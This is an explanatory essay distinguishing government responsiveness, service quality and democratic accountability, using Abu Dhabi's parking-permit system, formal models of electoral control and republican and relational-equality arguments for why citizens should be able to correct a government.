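# Government responsiveness and democratic accountability: why good service is not the same as citizen control

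## What do responsiveness, service quality and accountability mean?

Government responsiveness is the degree to which a government's actions match what people want and change as those wants change. Accountability is a relation in which an office-holder must explain their conduct to a forum, such as an electorate, parliament, court or auditor, that can judge the conduct and impose consequences. Both ideas are central to democratic theory, but people often confuse them with the quality of public services, which is how fast, accurate, fair and easy to use a service is, regardless of who decided its aims. A government can do well on one of these three and badly on another.

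Residents of Abu Dhabi, the emirate that in practice leads the United Arab Emirates, need a permit to use residential parking spaces. *The Department of Municipalities and Transport transfers resident parking permit services*, an undated announcement by Abu Dhabi Media Office, describes a system that takes the applicant's tenancy contract, identity card and vehicle registration from other government databases, so she doesn't have to upload anything. The system issues the permit as soon as she pays the fee and any outstanding parking fines, and staff review the details afterwards, within 14 days.

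The Integrated Transport Centre's *Villa/Resident Parking Permit* page lists a maximum of four permits for an apartment if the residents are Emirati nationals and two if they are not, though an inspector's report can allow more. Suppose a foreign family with three cars thinks the limit should be the same for everyone. They can ask for an inspector, but they cannot vote out whoever set the limit. According to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), all executive, legislative and judicial authority in the country ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers. Political parties are illegal, the only elections are limited ones for a federal advisory body, and non-citizens make up the overwhelming majority of the population.

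In this example, service quality is how quickly the permit is issued. Responsiveness is whether the limit fits what residents want and would change if their wishes changed. Accountability is whether anyone has to justify the limit to residents, or to a body acting for them, and could face consequences for a bad answer. If the rulers raised the limit tomorrow because a survey showed that families were unhappy, responsiveness would increase but accountability would not change.

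### What service quality adds

Good service still matters. Before 2023, a disabled person in the UAE had to apply for a parking permit in person. Zero Project's *Streamlining parking permit access for persons with disabilities in the UAE* (2025) describes the free, six-step online application that replaced this process. It works the same way in all seven emirates, and people who cannot complete it alone can get a home visit. Approval used to take weeks and now takes hours or minutes (Zero Project gives both). Satisfaction is above 92%, and one user says the permit gave her "true independence and dignity".

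All of that would be true no matter who had decided which disabilities qualify, and a well-run office can administer a bad rule well. Fairness is the part of service quality most likely to mislead here, because rules can also be called fair. Fair service means that staff or software treat applicants alike when the rule treats them alike. An office that gives every foreign household exactly two permits is fair in that sense, but whether Emirati households should get four is a question about the fairness of the rule.

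People may confuse good service with good policy partly because service is what they can see. They can see that a permit arrives in seconds, for example, but not the reasoning behind a limit of two. The appendix to *On Policy Responsiveness* suggests that people who cannot easily observe a policy may infer it partly from conditions they can observe, such as pollution. It adds that in most areas of government people struggle to tell who is responsible for those conditions, which may weaken policymakers' incentive to address them.

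### Responsiveness, from preferences to policy

In *Democratization and Public Opposition*, the opening chapter of *Polyarchy*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1971) took as a key characteristic of democracy the "continuing responsiveness of the government to the preferences of its citizens", with those citizens counted as political equals. He reserved the word "democracy" for a system that responds completely, or almost completely, to all its citizens. He used this ideal as one end of a scale on which to place real governments, and he thought no large country had reached it.

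The word "continuing" matters. A government might do what people want this year by luck, or because the rulers happen to share popular tastes. For the match to last, Dahl held, citizens need unimpaired opportunities to do three things:

1. form preferences;
2. signify those preferences to fellow citizens and to the government, individually and together;
3. have the government weigh them equally, whatever their content and whoever holds them.

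In a country of millions, these opportunities require institutions. Dahl named eight institutional guarantees: freedom to form and join organisations, freedom of expression, the right to vote, eligibility for public office, the right of political leaders to compete for support, alternative sources of information, free and fair elections, and institutions that make policy depend on votes and other expressions of preference.

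Dahl tied lasting responsiveness to the freedom to oppose the government, but he introduced this connection as an assumption and declined to defend his assumptions at any length. It is a causal claim, and it could be false of a particular government. He also distinguished two things that regimes can have in different amounts: public contestation, meaning how openly people may oppose the government, and inclusiveness, meaning what share of the population may take part. Britain at the end of the eighteenth century had highly developed contestation within a tiny electorate. The Soviet Union of 1971 had universal suffrage and almost no contestation, and Dahl thought that a right to participate loses much of its significance without a right to oppose.

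G. Bingham Powell, another American political scientist, defined "democratic responsiveness" in *The Chain of Responsiveness* (2004) as what happens when the democratic process induces the government to form and implement the policies that citizens want. The chain starts with citizens' policy preferences, which shape their votes. The votes produce an election result that determines who the policymakers are, and the policymakers then make and carry out policy.

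Every link between citizens' preferences and government policy can break, and Powell's essay in the *Journal of Democracy*'s series *The Quality of Democracy* (2004) lists ways this can happen. Someone may control the information citizens use to form their preferences. Parties may talk about policy so incoherently that a vote for one of them conveys little. The election may produce an unrepresentative result, or the winners may switch parties once in office. Even if every link holds, citizens' preferences are complicated enough that it may be unclear which policy would be faithful to them, and events outside anyone's control affect the outcome.

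Powell's verb "induces" excludes the Abu Dhabi survey. A ruler who reads the survey and raises the parking limit has responded to what people want, but no election made him do it. It therefore seems best to use "responsiveness" for any match between wants and policy, and to keep Powell's longer phrase, "democratic responsiveness", for a match that the democratic process produces. The paper *On Democratic Responsiveness* also leaves responsiveness out of the definition of democracy. It follows the political scientist Leonardo Morlino in treating responsiveness as a quality that working democracies have to varying degrees, and it cites Dahl's later view that citizens' ability to get the government to do what they want justifies democracy but does not define it.

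### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" is harder to define. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to a "dustbin filled with good intentions". One of the usages he found too broad to be useful is O'Connell's, in which accountability is present when public services are good, cheap and courteous. By that definition, the Abu Dhabi parking office may well be accountable already, and the foreign family with three cars has no remaining grounds for complaint.

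Bovens, who teaches public administration at Utrecht, proposed a narrower definition. An actor, such as an official or an agency, must inform a forum about its conduct and explain and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the parking limit, the department that set it would have to tell a forum how the limit works, give its reasons for four permits in one case and two in the other, and take questions. If the forum found the reasons poor, it might block or amend the limit, a minister might have to resign, or the department might get humiliating press coverage.

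For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never used, distinguishes being held to account from merely volunteering information. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because forums also give praise and rewards, and because ombudsmen in many countries are often effective in getting people redress without any formal power to punish.

Publishing data is not enough to meet Bovens's test, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. Consultation is not enough either, because it feeds wishes into a decision beforehand, while accountability, in his usage, concerns what the actor has to answer for afterwards. Bovens says that accountability "should also be distinguished from responsiveness and participation". An example from Abu Dhabi shows the difference. In October 2025 its Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a feature for TAMM, the emirate's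 app for more than 1,100 public and private services, that will let residents propose services and vote on them. This is participation, and it may be quite useful, but the announcement mentions no duty on any official to justify the outcome to the people who voted.

The political scientist Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of accountability in the literature, objected to this vocabulary. He argued that talk of "an actor and a forum" renames parts that scholars already understood and blurs the line between accountability and other limits on power. He has a point about the proliferation of terms, but Bovens does draw that line. In his text, orders, budgets and laws control officials but are not accountability mechanisms, because they do not in themselves make the official explain anything to anyone. People who use the word "forum" also have to specify to whom the official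 answers, which looser usage lets them skip.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes that question central. Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, separates two ideas:

- **Forensic accountability** means that a tribunal can assess a person's actions against an established norm. A court trying a corrupt minister is the standard case. Strictly speaking the minister is accountable to the law, and the judges apply a standard that they did not choose for the occasion.
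- **Agent accountability** is what an agent owes to a principal, the person whose business the agent is doing. Waldron's example is the estate agent who finds him a house. Waldron can demand a full account at any time, judge it by whatever standard he thinks right, and dismiss the agent if he is unhappy.

If the parking office refuses a foreign family its second permit, a tribunal with the power to hear the case could find that the office broke its own rule. That would be forensic accountability, but it would not change the limit of two. Citizens speak as principals when they accept that the rule is lawful and was applied correctly, but say they want a different one. Waldron thinks democracy depends on citizens being able to speak that way.

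Waldron also holds that an agent owes the account even when no one suspects wrongdoing and sanctions are not in question. Officials doing the people's business owe them an account "of even their wisest and most impeccable behaviour". Why anyone should insist on this from officials who already serve them well is a question for moral argument rather than definition. Waldron differs only slightly from Bovens about consequences, because Waldron's principal always has the power to dismiss the agent. He claims only that the agent must explain even when she is not thinking of using that power. The duty to inform and give reasons, without any such power behind it, is called answerability.

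Waldron distinguishes agents from trustees, and the distinction fits well-run governments that nobody elected. A trustee manages property for a beneficiary, who may benefit greatly but is mostly passive. To demand an account, she has to go to court under strict conditions, and the court will hold the trustee only to the terms somebody else set when creating the trust. Waldron sees something like this in the Venetian republic, where everyone agreed that government was the public's business, but ordinary members of the public had no recognised right to ask how it was going.

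Even an absolute monarchy has a kind of accountability. A king cannot do everything himself, so he appoints officials who answer to him. If he has promised to look after his people, he can punish a sheriff who neglects them. This is upward accountability, in which officials answer to their superiors and not to the people they serve. It may well improve the sheriff's conduct, but it gives the people no way to hold the king to account.

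### Elections, oversight and redress

Citizens of a democracy can call government to account in several ways, which correct different mistakes.

Elections let voters judge a government's whole record and remove it, though they cannot reverse a single decision such as the refusal of one family's permit. The prospect of removal may also influence what the government does between elections. Elections also solve a problem that arises whenever an agent has more than one principal, which is that the principals may disagree. Waldron and his wife, for example, have to settle any disagreement about what they want from their estate agent before they can bid on a house or dismiss him. Disagreement among millions of citizens is far greater. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that the people cannot act as one without a sovereign to unite them, and so cannot act as one against the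 sovereign. Waldron replies that once people share a political community, they may find ways of acting together that no longer depend on the ruler. In his view, elections are partly a procedure for settling disagreements about whether to keep an agent.

Other institutions provide some oversight between elections. Bovens describes a chain in which civil servants answer to a minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. Courts, auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen oversee government from outside this chain. Many of them rely on parliament to press for change, because an ombudsman or audit office can usually expose waste and recommend a change but cannot enforce it. They also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many officials handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who made it. The overseers may then have to hold the whole organisation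 responsible or let its head take the blame.

Individual redress means that one person gets a decision reversed or receives compensation. Waldron grounds redress in democratic theory by arguing that government owes an account to people individually as well as collectively. Someone whose rights the state has ignored has a legitimate complaint whether or not a majority cares about it. Redress has the same limit as forensic accountability generally. After the family wins its second permit, the next family is still subject to the same rule, and only a court that can test the rule against a higher law could go further.

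### Accountable but not responsive

In *Accountability and Authority* (1999), the political theorist John Ferejohn describes accountability as a property of institutional structures and responsiveness as a consequence of how people interact within those structures. One can therefore look for accountability in the rules about who must report to whom and what may follow. Responsiveness shows up only in behaviour, so the same electoral rules might produce close attention to public wishes in one decade and very little in another.

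Ferejohn added that responsiveness measures how much accountability a structure permits. This makes sense for elected politicians deciding ordinary policy, but not for courts or for governments without real elections. His own best example, judges, shows why it fails for courts. People want government to respond to them about roads, universities, welfare and the protection of natural resources, where the answer depends on what citizens wish to do together. They do not want the same from judges, and perhaps not from whoever manages monetary policy. Judges should be accountable to someone so that they are not corrupt or partisan, but a judge who decided cases by popular preference would be a bad judge. If responsiveness were the measure, a well-supervised judge would seem unaccountable.

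A government can have either property without the other, so there are four combinations. In the table, "accountable" means accountable to the people or to an institution acting on their behalf.

| | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsive** | The elected government of Canada | The government of Abu Dhabi, as a provider of services |
| **Not responsive** | Federal judges in the United States | Charles I of England, ruling without a parliament |

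Both properties are matters of degree, so the cells are approximate. Canada is the easiest to place. Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy*, compared it with the United Kingdom and the United States and found that policy responds to public preferences, and that voters adjust their demands when a government goes too far in one direction. American federal judges belong in their cell only if accountability is understood in the forensic sense. Congress can impeach and remove a judge for serious misconduct, and higher courts can reverse a ruling, but no electorate can dismiss a federal judge for an unpopular decision. Waldron therefore says they are not accountable as agents at all.

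Charles I governed without a parliament from 1629 to 1640 and raised money that no parliament had granted him. On the scaffold, he accepted that his subjects should have laws to protect their lives and goods, but said that a share in government was "nothing pertaining to them". The example is slightly complicated because a court had by then held him to account in the forensic sense, though only after a civil war.

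Abu Dhabi's placement is the least certain of the four. The evidence that it responds to residents comes largely from the government, whose officials speak of "anticipatory government" and of an "AI public servant" that renews licences and pays utility bills in the background. These claims are about services, and are little evidence of whether the emirate's laws follow what residents want. The evidence on accountability is stronger, although it covers the whole UAE. Freedom House gives the country 5 points out of 40 for political rights, and 0 out of 4 each for government openness and judicial independence. It gives 2 out of 4 for safeguards against corruption, as might be expected where officials answer to their superiors. If Dahl's assumption is correct, no government should be able to stay responsive but unaccountable for long, because without opposition and free information its policies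 will drift away from what people want.

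## How does the threat of removal make governments responsive, and what else does?

Dahl assumed that a government will not stay responsive for long unless people are free to oppose it. Economists and political scientists have since developed the sanctioning model of elections, which offers one reason he might be right. Officials want to keep their jobs, and voters can punish neglect by removing them.

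Robert Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973) gave the idea an early mathematical form. The officeholder in the model cares only about himself. Besides a salary, he collects "political income", such as campaign contributions from contractors whom the government has overpaid. More spending brings him more of this income, so he wants the government to spend more than the public wants. Voters therefore re-elect him only if spending stays under a limit. They cannot set the limit as low as they would like, because he would then do better to overspend for one term and lose re-election. How close they get to the level they want depends on his salary, the frequency of elections and the political income available.

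Barro's voters can see what the officeholder does. Ferejohn (1986) dropped that assumption in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. His incumbent learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how hard to work, while voters see only the result, which is effort multiplied by conditions. They cannot tell whether a poor result comes from low effort or bad conditions, so they re-elect any incumbent whose result reaches a target. The incumbent stops trying for the rest of the term if the target is too high, and does just enough to reach it if it is too low. Campaign promises play no part in the model because nothing makes politicians keep them.

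### A worked example

A simpler version of these models shows how much responsiveness depends on what voters can detect. Suppose office is worth W per term to an official, and he loses c, in effort or forgone gains, by serving voters properly. A benefit one term away is worth only a fraction d of what it would be worth to him now. Voters always re-elect him if he serves them, but if he neglects them, they find out and remove him with probability q.

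An official who always serves gets W − c in every term, which is worth (W − c)/(1 − d) in total. An official who always neglects voters gets the full W, but he survives each election only with probability 1 − q, so his prospects are worth W/(1 − d + qd). Serving pays if

(W − c)/(1 − d) ≥ W/(1 − d + qd),

which rearranges to

c ≤ qdW/(1 − d + qd).

With W = 100 and d = 0.8, the limits are:

| Chance that voters detect and punish neglect (q) | Highest cost at which serving still pays |
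|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.05 | about 17 |

In the top row, an official who pays 80 per term keeps 20. Keeping 20 every term is worth 20/0.2 = 100, the same as taking 100 once and losing office.

The right-hand column shows the most that citizens can demand. When the chance of detecting neglect falls from certainty to one in four, this maximum falls by less than half, because a neglectful official faces the risk of detection every term. When the chance falls further, to one in twenty, the maximum loses two-thirds of what remains.

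Now suppose that citizens want a bus service that costs the official 40. He provides it unless q drops below one in six. If the town's only newspaper closed and q fell from 1 to 0.25, the buses would run as before, and passengers surveyed would report nothing wrong. The loss would show up later, perhaps when fuel prices pushed the cost to 60. Under the old level of scrutiny the official would have kept up the service, but now he would let it decline. He might also keep up the service for a while because he has not noticed that fewer people are watching.

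The ceiling also rises with W and d. Ferejohn likewise found that voters have more control when office is more valuable and politicians are more patient. An official in his last permitted term has no future term to protect, so his ceiling is zero. If voters foresee this, they will not elect him to a last term, which makes the term before it the last one in practice. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier term, so the threat of removal can fail in all of them. Parties may prevent this, since they outlive their members and can reward good behaviour at the end of a career.

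Using a single q ignores disagreement among voters. Suppose three voters each judge the incumbent only by what they personally receive. He needs two of their votes, so he ignores whoever demands the most. That voter lowers her demand to get back into the majority, which leaves another voter demanding the most, and they keep undercutting one another until all three demand nothing. Ferejohn concluded that such an electorate has no control over the incumbent. Voters regain control if they judge him by how the whole country is doing, though they may well disagree about how to measure that.

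Ferejohn's paper also contained an error that took decades to correct. He thought voters should set the same target every term, but Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment on *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, showed that voters do better by growing more lenient, because the prospect of easier terms later makes an official work harder now to stay. In one simple case, the official's chance of re-election starts at one half and climbs towards about 68 percent. Voters may therefore still control a long-serving politician with a safe seat.

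Better detection isn't always good for voters, either. Politicians adapt to what voters know, and *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* points out that this sometimes produces worse policy or leaves voters with less information for choosing good politicians in future.

### Choosing good politicians

In Ferejohn's model all politicians are alike, so voters lose nothing by carrying out their threat to remove one. Suppose instead that a minister has missed her target but voters still think she would do better than her challenger. Removing her would then hurt the voters too. If they are thinking about the next term, they will keep her, and she can expect them to.

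The political scientist James Fearon based a rival account on this difficulty. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), he contrasted sanctioning poor performance with selecting "good types", politicians who would act as voters wish even without the threat of removal. He thought selection better describes voting when voters believe they can hardly observe or interpret what politicians do, and when candidates differ in ways voters can recognise.

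Selection and sanctioning are fully consistent if politicians differ in whether they are tempted to shirk at all (Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu 2018). Neglect is then evidence that the incumbent is the type who is tempted, so voters who remove her are both punishing the neglect and trying to choose a better successor.

*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) combines the accounts in a model without term limits. Some politicians always work, and the others are opportunists who work only when it benefits them. When the work takes little effort, performance is easy to monitor and politicians are patient, voters can get good behaviour from everyone from the start, but they can also end up with opportunists who periodically hold office and shirk. Which happens depends on political norms. Under less favourable conditions, nothing fully disciplines the opportunists, but voters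 always end up with a good politician and keep him in office permanently, because every opportunist eventually reveals himself.

"Eventually" could mean a very long time, and the result requires that good politicians exist and that voters can replace bad ones. It is therefore no reason to worry less about weak monitoring in any particular decade. In the model, a good record is also hard to interpret, because an opportunist under enough pressure behaves exactly like a good type. If the newspaper closes, the opportunist eventually stops behaving like the good type, who carries on as before.

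### Anticipating a verdict

An official who serves voters in order to be re-elected acts on a forecast of what they will think at the next election. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge called this "anticipatory representation" in *Rethinking Representation* (2003). She contrasted it with "promissory" representation, in which a politician makes promises at one election and voters judge at the next whether she kept them. An anticipatory representative may break a promise if she expects voters to be glad of it by polling day.

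Mansbridge held that anticipatory representation does not meet the standards of accountability that theorists developed for promises, and that it needs standards concerning deliberation instead. This is because a politician who faces re-election in two years can spend that time trying to change how people will vote. She may persuade them by explaining a policy honestly, or she may mislead them, and voters who re-elect her are in a very different position in each case.

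Abu Dhabi's "anticipatory government" also relies on forecasts, but it forecasts residents' needs rather than voters' judgements. Voters can remove a legislator at the next election if she misjudges what they will think. If a department wrongly predicts that a family will not need a parking permit, the family goes without one, and the department suffers only if a superior objects. In the worked example, q is zero for residents who cannot punish neglect, and the ceiling on what they can demand is also zero. They may still receive a great deal from the government, but for reasons other than the threat of removal.

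### Do voters punish the right things?

Voters almost certainly respond to results. Scores of studies have linked election outcomes to economic conditions, and Achen and Bartels (2016), in *Democracy for Realists*, accept that the effect is substantial. They cite Gerald Kramer, who found that economic fluctuations, especially election-year changes in income, accounted for about half of the variation in the vote in American congressional elections from 1896 to 1964.

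Achen and Bartels doubt that voters judge results well. People may not know whether a president caused a recession, and may even misjudge whether their own lives have improved. In an earlier paper, *Blind Retrospection* (2004), they reported that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks. In their best-known case, they found that communities affected by a series of shark attacks on the New Jersey shore in 1916 turned against President Woodrow Wilson.

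Suppose voters in the worked example also punish blindly, removing the incumbent over bad weather one term in four, however well he has served. This lowers d from 0.8 to 0.6, just as if he were less patient. The ceilings of 80, 50 and 17 fall to 60, 27 and 7. The bus service that costs 40 would now disappear at q = 0.25, even though voters are as likely as before to catch neglect.

The shark finding has not held up well. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall compared every fatal shark attack in American history with county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect. The New Jersey result also weakened when they changed the statistical specification or corrected errors in the town data. They ran the same kind of analysis on nearly 600 state elections with no shark attacks and got an estimate as large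 as New Jersey's in 32 percent of them.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that Fowler and Hall had ignored the politics of the period and made statistical errors of their own. But one state in one election is a weak basis for a general claim about voters, and the test that covers 140 years found no effect. Droughts and floods matter more to the argument because there are many more of them.

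Even where bad weather does cost incumbents votes, voters may not be foolish. In Ferejohn's model, removing incumbents in bad times is part of voters' best available rule, because they cannot tell bad luck from low effort and would invite excuses if they tried. *Learning about Voter Rationality* adds that a disaster can teach voters something about an incumbent that they could not have learned in a quiet year, so he may lose votes after a flood because of what they learned. This defence is stronger for floods, after which governments have to organise relief, than for shark attacks.

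Evidence from India suggests that voters notice how the government responds to bad weather. The economist Chris Blattman discusses a study of rainfall, public relief and elections there. It found that voters punish the ruling party for weather beyond its control, but that fewer do so when it responds vigorously. American findings conflict. Some researchers report that voters punish indiscriminately, and others report that voters take relief efforts into account. Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues (2020) argue in *Natural Disasters, 'Partisan Retrospection,' and U.S. Presidential Elections* that partisanship is part of the explanation.

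An electorate can also hold an incumbent to account even if most of its members don't. If 45 percent of voters always support one party and 45 percent always support the other, the remaining 10 percent decide the election, and the incumbent has to worry about what they notice. Achen and Bartels have probably shown that electoral punishment is noisy. That reduces how much voters can demand, perhaps by a lot, but they can still demand something.

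### Responsiveness without a threat from voters

Officials may also serve people well when they have no election to fear. The officeholder in Barro's model is selfish, but he provides some public goods even without elections because he uses them himself. Real officials have other reasons to serve people well, and each can fail in its own way.

| Why officials serve | What could end it, even if citizens want the same things as before |
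|---|---|
| Voters can remove them | Voters lose the means to detect failure or to replace anyone |
| Superiors order them to | The superiors' priorities change, or they stop checking |
| They fear unrest | The police become better at preventing protest |
| Professional norms make neglect shameful | New staff arrive with different norms |
| The ruler is benevolent | The ruler dies, or changes his mind about what is good for people |

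Superiors who can remove officials can make them responsive in the same way voters can. Kartik and colleagues apply their model to bureaucrats whom politicians can replace. The same ceiling then limits what the superior can demand, and citizens benefit only to the extent that the superior wants what they want. Pressure from superiors is one explanation scholars offer for why local officials in China answer complaints. Citizens can also punish governments through unrest, but taking part is dangerous, and a ruler can make unrest less likely by policing people as well as by serving them.

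We cannot tell from the service alone which of these reasons is at work. In the bus example, an elected official provides the service that costs 40 if voters would catch neglect one time in four. An appointed official whose superior inspects just as effectively also provides it, as does a manager who would be ashamed to run a bad service. The timetable and passenger surveys are the same in all three cases. A lack of dismissals does not settle the matter either. An official who always serves never loses office in the worked example, so there would be no dismissals whether the threat was working perfectly or did not exist.

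To separate these reasons, researchers need a case where one changes and the others stay the same. Term limits may provide one, because an official who cannot run again cannot lose re-election. If service gets worse in the final term, the threat of removal was probably part of what kept it better before. But officials in their final term also have more experience and have already won at least one election, which could also affect service. Some researchers therefore compare officials who serve under shorter and longer limits, as Aruoba and colleagues describe. No such comparison is possible in Abu Dhabi, because its rulers have never faced an election they could lose.

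## Why should people want the power to correct a government that already serves them well?

Imagine two states, Norland and Sudland, with the same laws, taxes, buses and hospitals. People in both report being equally happy. Norland's citizens can vote their government out and challenge its decisions in court. Sudland's rulers govern just as well, but nobody outside the ruling group can overrule or remove them. Philosophers disagree about whether Sudland's citizens are missing anything that matters.

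Waldron would say that the Sudlander is missing an account of what her rulers do, because agents owe their principals one even when their work is faultless. Agents must also give that account in terms the principal can understand, as a lawyer must when explaining a plea bargain to a client. But this applies only if Sudland's rulers are the people's agents. Waldron notes that in some monarchies the country and its people count as the king's property. Such a king could reply that how he governs is his own business, and the Sudlander needs a reason to think he is wrong.

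### The kind master

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, finds a reason in Roman political thought, in which a slave remained a slave however much latitude a kind master allowed. The slave's choices still depended on the master's will. Applied to a government like Sudland's, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One agent dominates another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will, whether or not it ever does.
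2. Domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, the choices that are important for living well in a particular society. Examples are speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs.
3. A government that its citizens cannot control has this power over their basic liberties.
4. Such a government therefore dominates its citizens in an objectionable way, however well it treats them.

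Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets him say what he likes at election time. The worker speaks without interference, but only because the employer allows it.

According to Pettit, the philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that premise 1 makes domination inescapable, because any group of people could in principle band together and overpower you. Pettit replies that the employer has power over the worker now, while strangers who might one day organise do not have it yet. This seems right, and it means that Sudland's rulers, like the employer, have that power now, since they are already organised and know what they can do.

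Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, offers republicans another way to answer some of Kolodny's objections, by locating domination in social structures. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that such an account is really about social hierarchy, which he thinks people should have been objecting to all along.

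It is harder to say what is wrong with a power that its holder will almost certainly never misuse. Pettit thinks such a power is a reason for concern however unlikely its use, though people will worry more as its use becomes more likely. His case is most persuasive when the weaker party has to keep the stronger one friendly. He proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A Sudland journalist fails it if the rulers could close her newspaper, even if they have never closed one. But Pettit also says that people can be dominated without knowing it, and readers who think only actual fear or harm counts will probably disagree.

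The argument also applies to less of what government does than it might seem to. Pettit sees no need to protect people against every trivial penalty, so a limit of two parking permits is hardly domination by itself. He also allows that social norms may be enough to restrain a powerful private person. Sudland's rulers might then say that their own professional norms restrain them. But rulers who control the police and the press have much influence over which norms survive.

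### Contestatory democracy

Every state taxes people and punishes them, so Pettit cannot ask for a state that never interferes. He asks that citizens share control over how it interferes. He describes three powers through which a state could dominate people, and a remedy for each:

| Power of the state | Remedy |
|---|---|
| To keep people inside its borders | A constitutional right to leave |
| To treat individuals differently as it pleases | The rule of law, with independent courts |
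| To impose whatever uniform laws it likes | Elections, and the right to contest what officials do |

Contestation is the most distinctive part of Pettit's (2009) account. He wanted citizens to check government together at elections and also "individually and in smaller groupings between elections", whether in the courts, in the media or on the streets. Someone in a permanent minority may never be on the winning side of an election, but she can still challenge the government in court.

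She may also lose the case, and Pettit does not promise that everyone will get their way. Suppose the government decides to build a prison behind your house. The system passes his "tough-luck test" if you have good reason to think that you were merely unlucky, because the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision without any hostility towards you. You may still believe that the decision was wrong and campaign against it. In Sudland, where the rulers could have put the prison anywhere and answer to nobody, you would have much less reason to think that you were merely unlucky.

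But a people strong enough to control the state might itself dominate individuals. Pettit answers that the people can act together only where institutions give them a plan. Drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly avoid collisions, but those rules give them no joint plan for attacking cyclists. This is only partly reassuring, because an electoral system does give a majority a plan for electing a party that promises to persecute a minority. The minority's safety then depends largely on whether the constitution and the courts would stop the party once in office. Pettit only sketches the institutions and does not try to show that they are feasible.

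### Living under superiors

Kolodny thinks that the trouble with unaccountable rulers is that they are above everyone else. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, asks what can be said for democracy and begins his reply, "Not that it gives people what they want." Kolodny (2023) traces its appeal to a claim that each of us has against standing below another person. With details from Pettit's summary of the book, the argument is roughly this:

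1. Everyone has a claim not to be another person's inferior in a social hierarchy.
2. The state has vast power over people, who can hardly escape it, and the state's decisions are really the decisions of particular people.
3. Those people are everyone else's superiors unless something tempers their power.
4. Power is tempered if, among other things, everyone has an equal opportunity to influence how officials use it.

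In Sudland, the rulers' greater influence over decisions makes me their inferior. If I had as much opportunity to influence those decisions as anyone else, nobody's greater influence would make me their inferior.

The philosopher Viehoff argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that kindness does not make people equals. A parent may care about a child's interests as much as her own, but the parent still decides and the child has to obey. Equal rights are not enough either. Viehoff imagines a marriage in which each spouse may bribe or threaten the other for their common good, but one has far more money to do it with and so ends up making most of the decisions. He concludes that equals need roughly equal power over their relationship, a requirement he calls "nonsubjection".

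Nonsubjection doesn't require everyone to take part. A wife who leaves every decision to her husband because she doesn't care may still be his equal, provided she could have equal control over anything that came to matter to her. The same would be true of a Norlander who never votes. She and a Sudlander might both ignore politics all their lives, but only the Norlander could have acted if she had started to care.

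Some people will doubt that marriage is a good guide to politics, because spouses share a life and a citizen may never meet the people who govern her. Viehoff assumes that his readers already find equality attractive in relationships, and he argues only briefly that it should extend to fellow citizens. Premise 1 of Kolodny's argument has a similar weakness. Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, asks whether Kolodny adequately explains why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves, and whether his defence of representative democracy is decisive.

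Equality may also require less than democracy. Viehoff accepts that two people can remain equals while an impartial outsider settles their disputes, and that drawing lots can preserve equality too. He needs the separate value of self-rule to explain why people would prefer to vote. Kolodny leaves open whether other conditions could temper officials' power without equal influence. As Pettit points out, Kolodny's formal version of equal influence is also undemanding. It requires only that votes would count equally if every pattern of voting were equally likely, so even a badly gerrymandered system could satisfy it. The relational argument therefore gives the Sudlander grounds for complaint against her rulers, but does not specify how much power over them would be enough.

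### Insurance

People also have a practical reason to want this power, whatever they believe about freedom or equality. Any government may make mistakes. Good rulers die or change their minds, and people come to want different things. If citizens can correct the government, they can end a bad period sooner. They therefore have reason to keep that power in good times, unless its drawbacks outweigh this benefit.

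A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose services are worth 100 a year under good government and 40 under bad government, which includes one that keeps providing what people wanted twenty years ago. Let p be the yearly chance that good government goes bad, and r the yearly chance that bad government ends. In the long run, a state spends a share p/(p + r) of its years under bad government. With invented but not absurd numbers:

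| | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that good government goes bad (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance per year that bad government ends (r) | 25% | 5% |
| Share of years under bad government | about 7% | about 29% |
| Average value of services per year | about 96 | about 83 |

Sudland's good years would have to be worth about 118 to make up the difference. Yet if both states start out well, the chance that neither goes wrong in the first ten years is about two in three. A decade of identical services is therefore weak evidence that the power to correct a government is worthless.

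Norland's advantage comes from ending bad government in four years on average instead of twenty. It would shrink if Sudland's rulers corrected their own mistakes quickly, or if Norland's voters carelessly replaced good governments with bad ones. If voters did this so often that p rose to 10 percent, the two states would do equally well, and above that Sudland would do better. Anyone who relies on this argument therefore has to show that voters are good enough at correcting their government.

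### Judging a government by its results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of a government's legitimacy, or right to rule. Input legitimacy comes from following the people's choices (government by the people), and output legitimacy comes from solving their common problems effectively (government for the people). Scharpf was writing about the European Union, whose citizens may not feel enough like one people to accept being outvoted by one another. He thought it could still earn some legitimacy by solving problems that its members could not solve alone.

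Scharpf's standard for output legitimacy included more than good results. He also looked for institutions that make governments serve the public and prevent them from abusing power, such as electoral accountability, independent expertise and negotiated agreement. A Sudland official who claimed output legitimacy could point to good results, but the country may lack such institutions.

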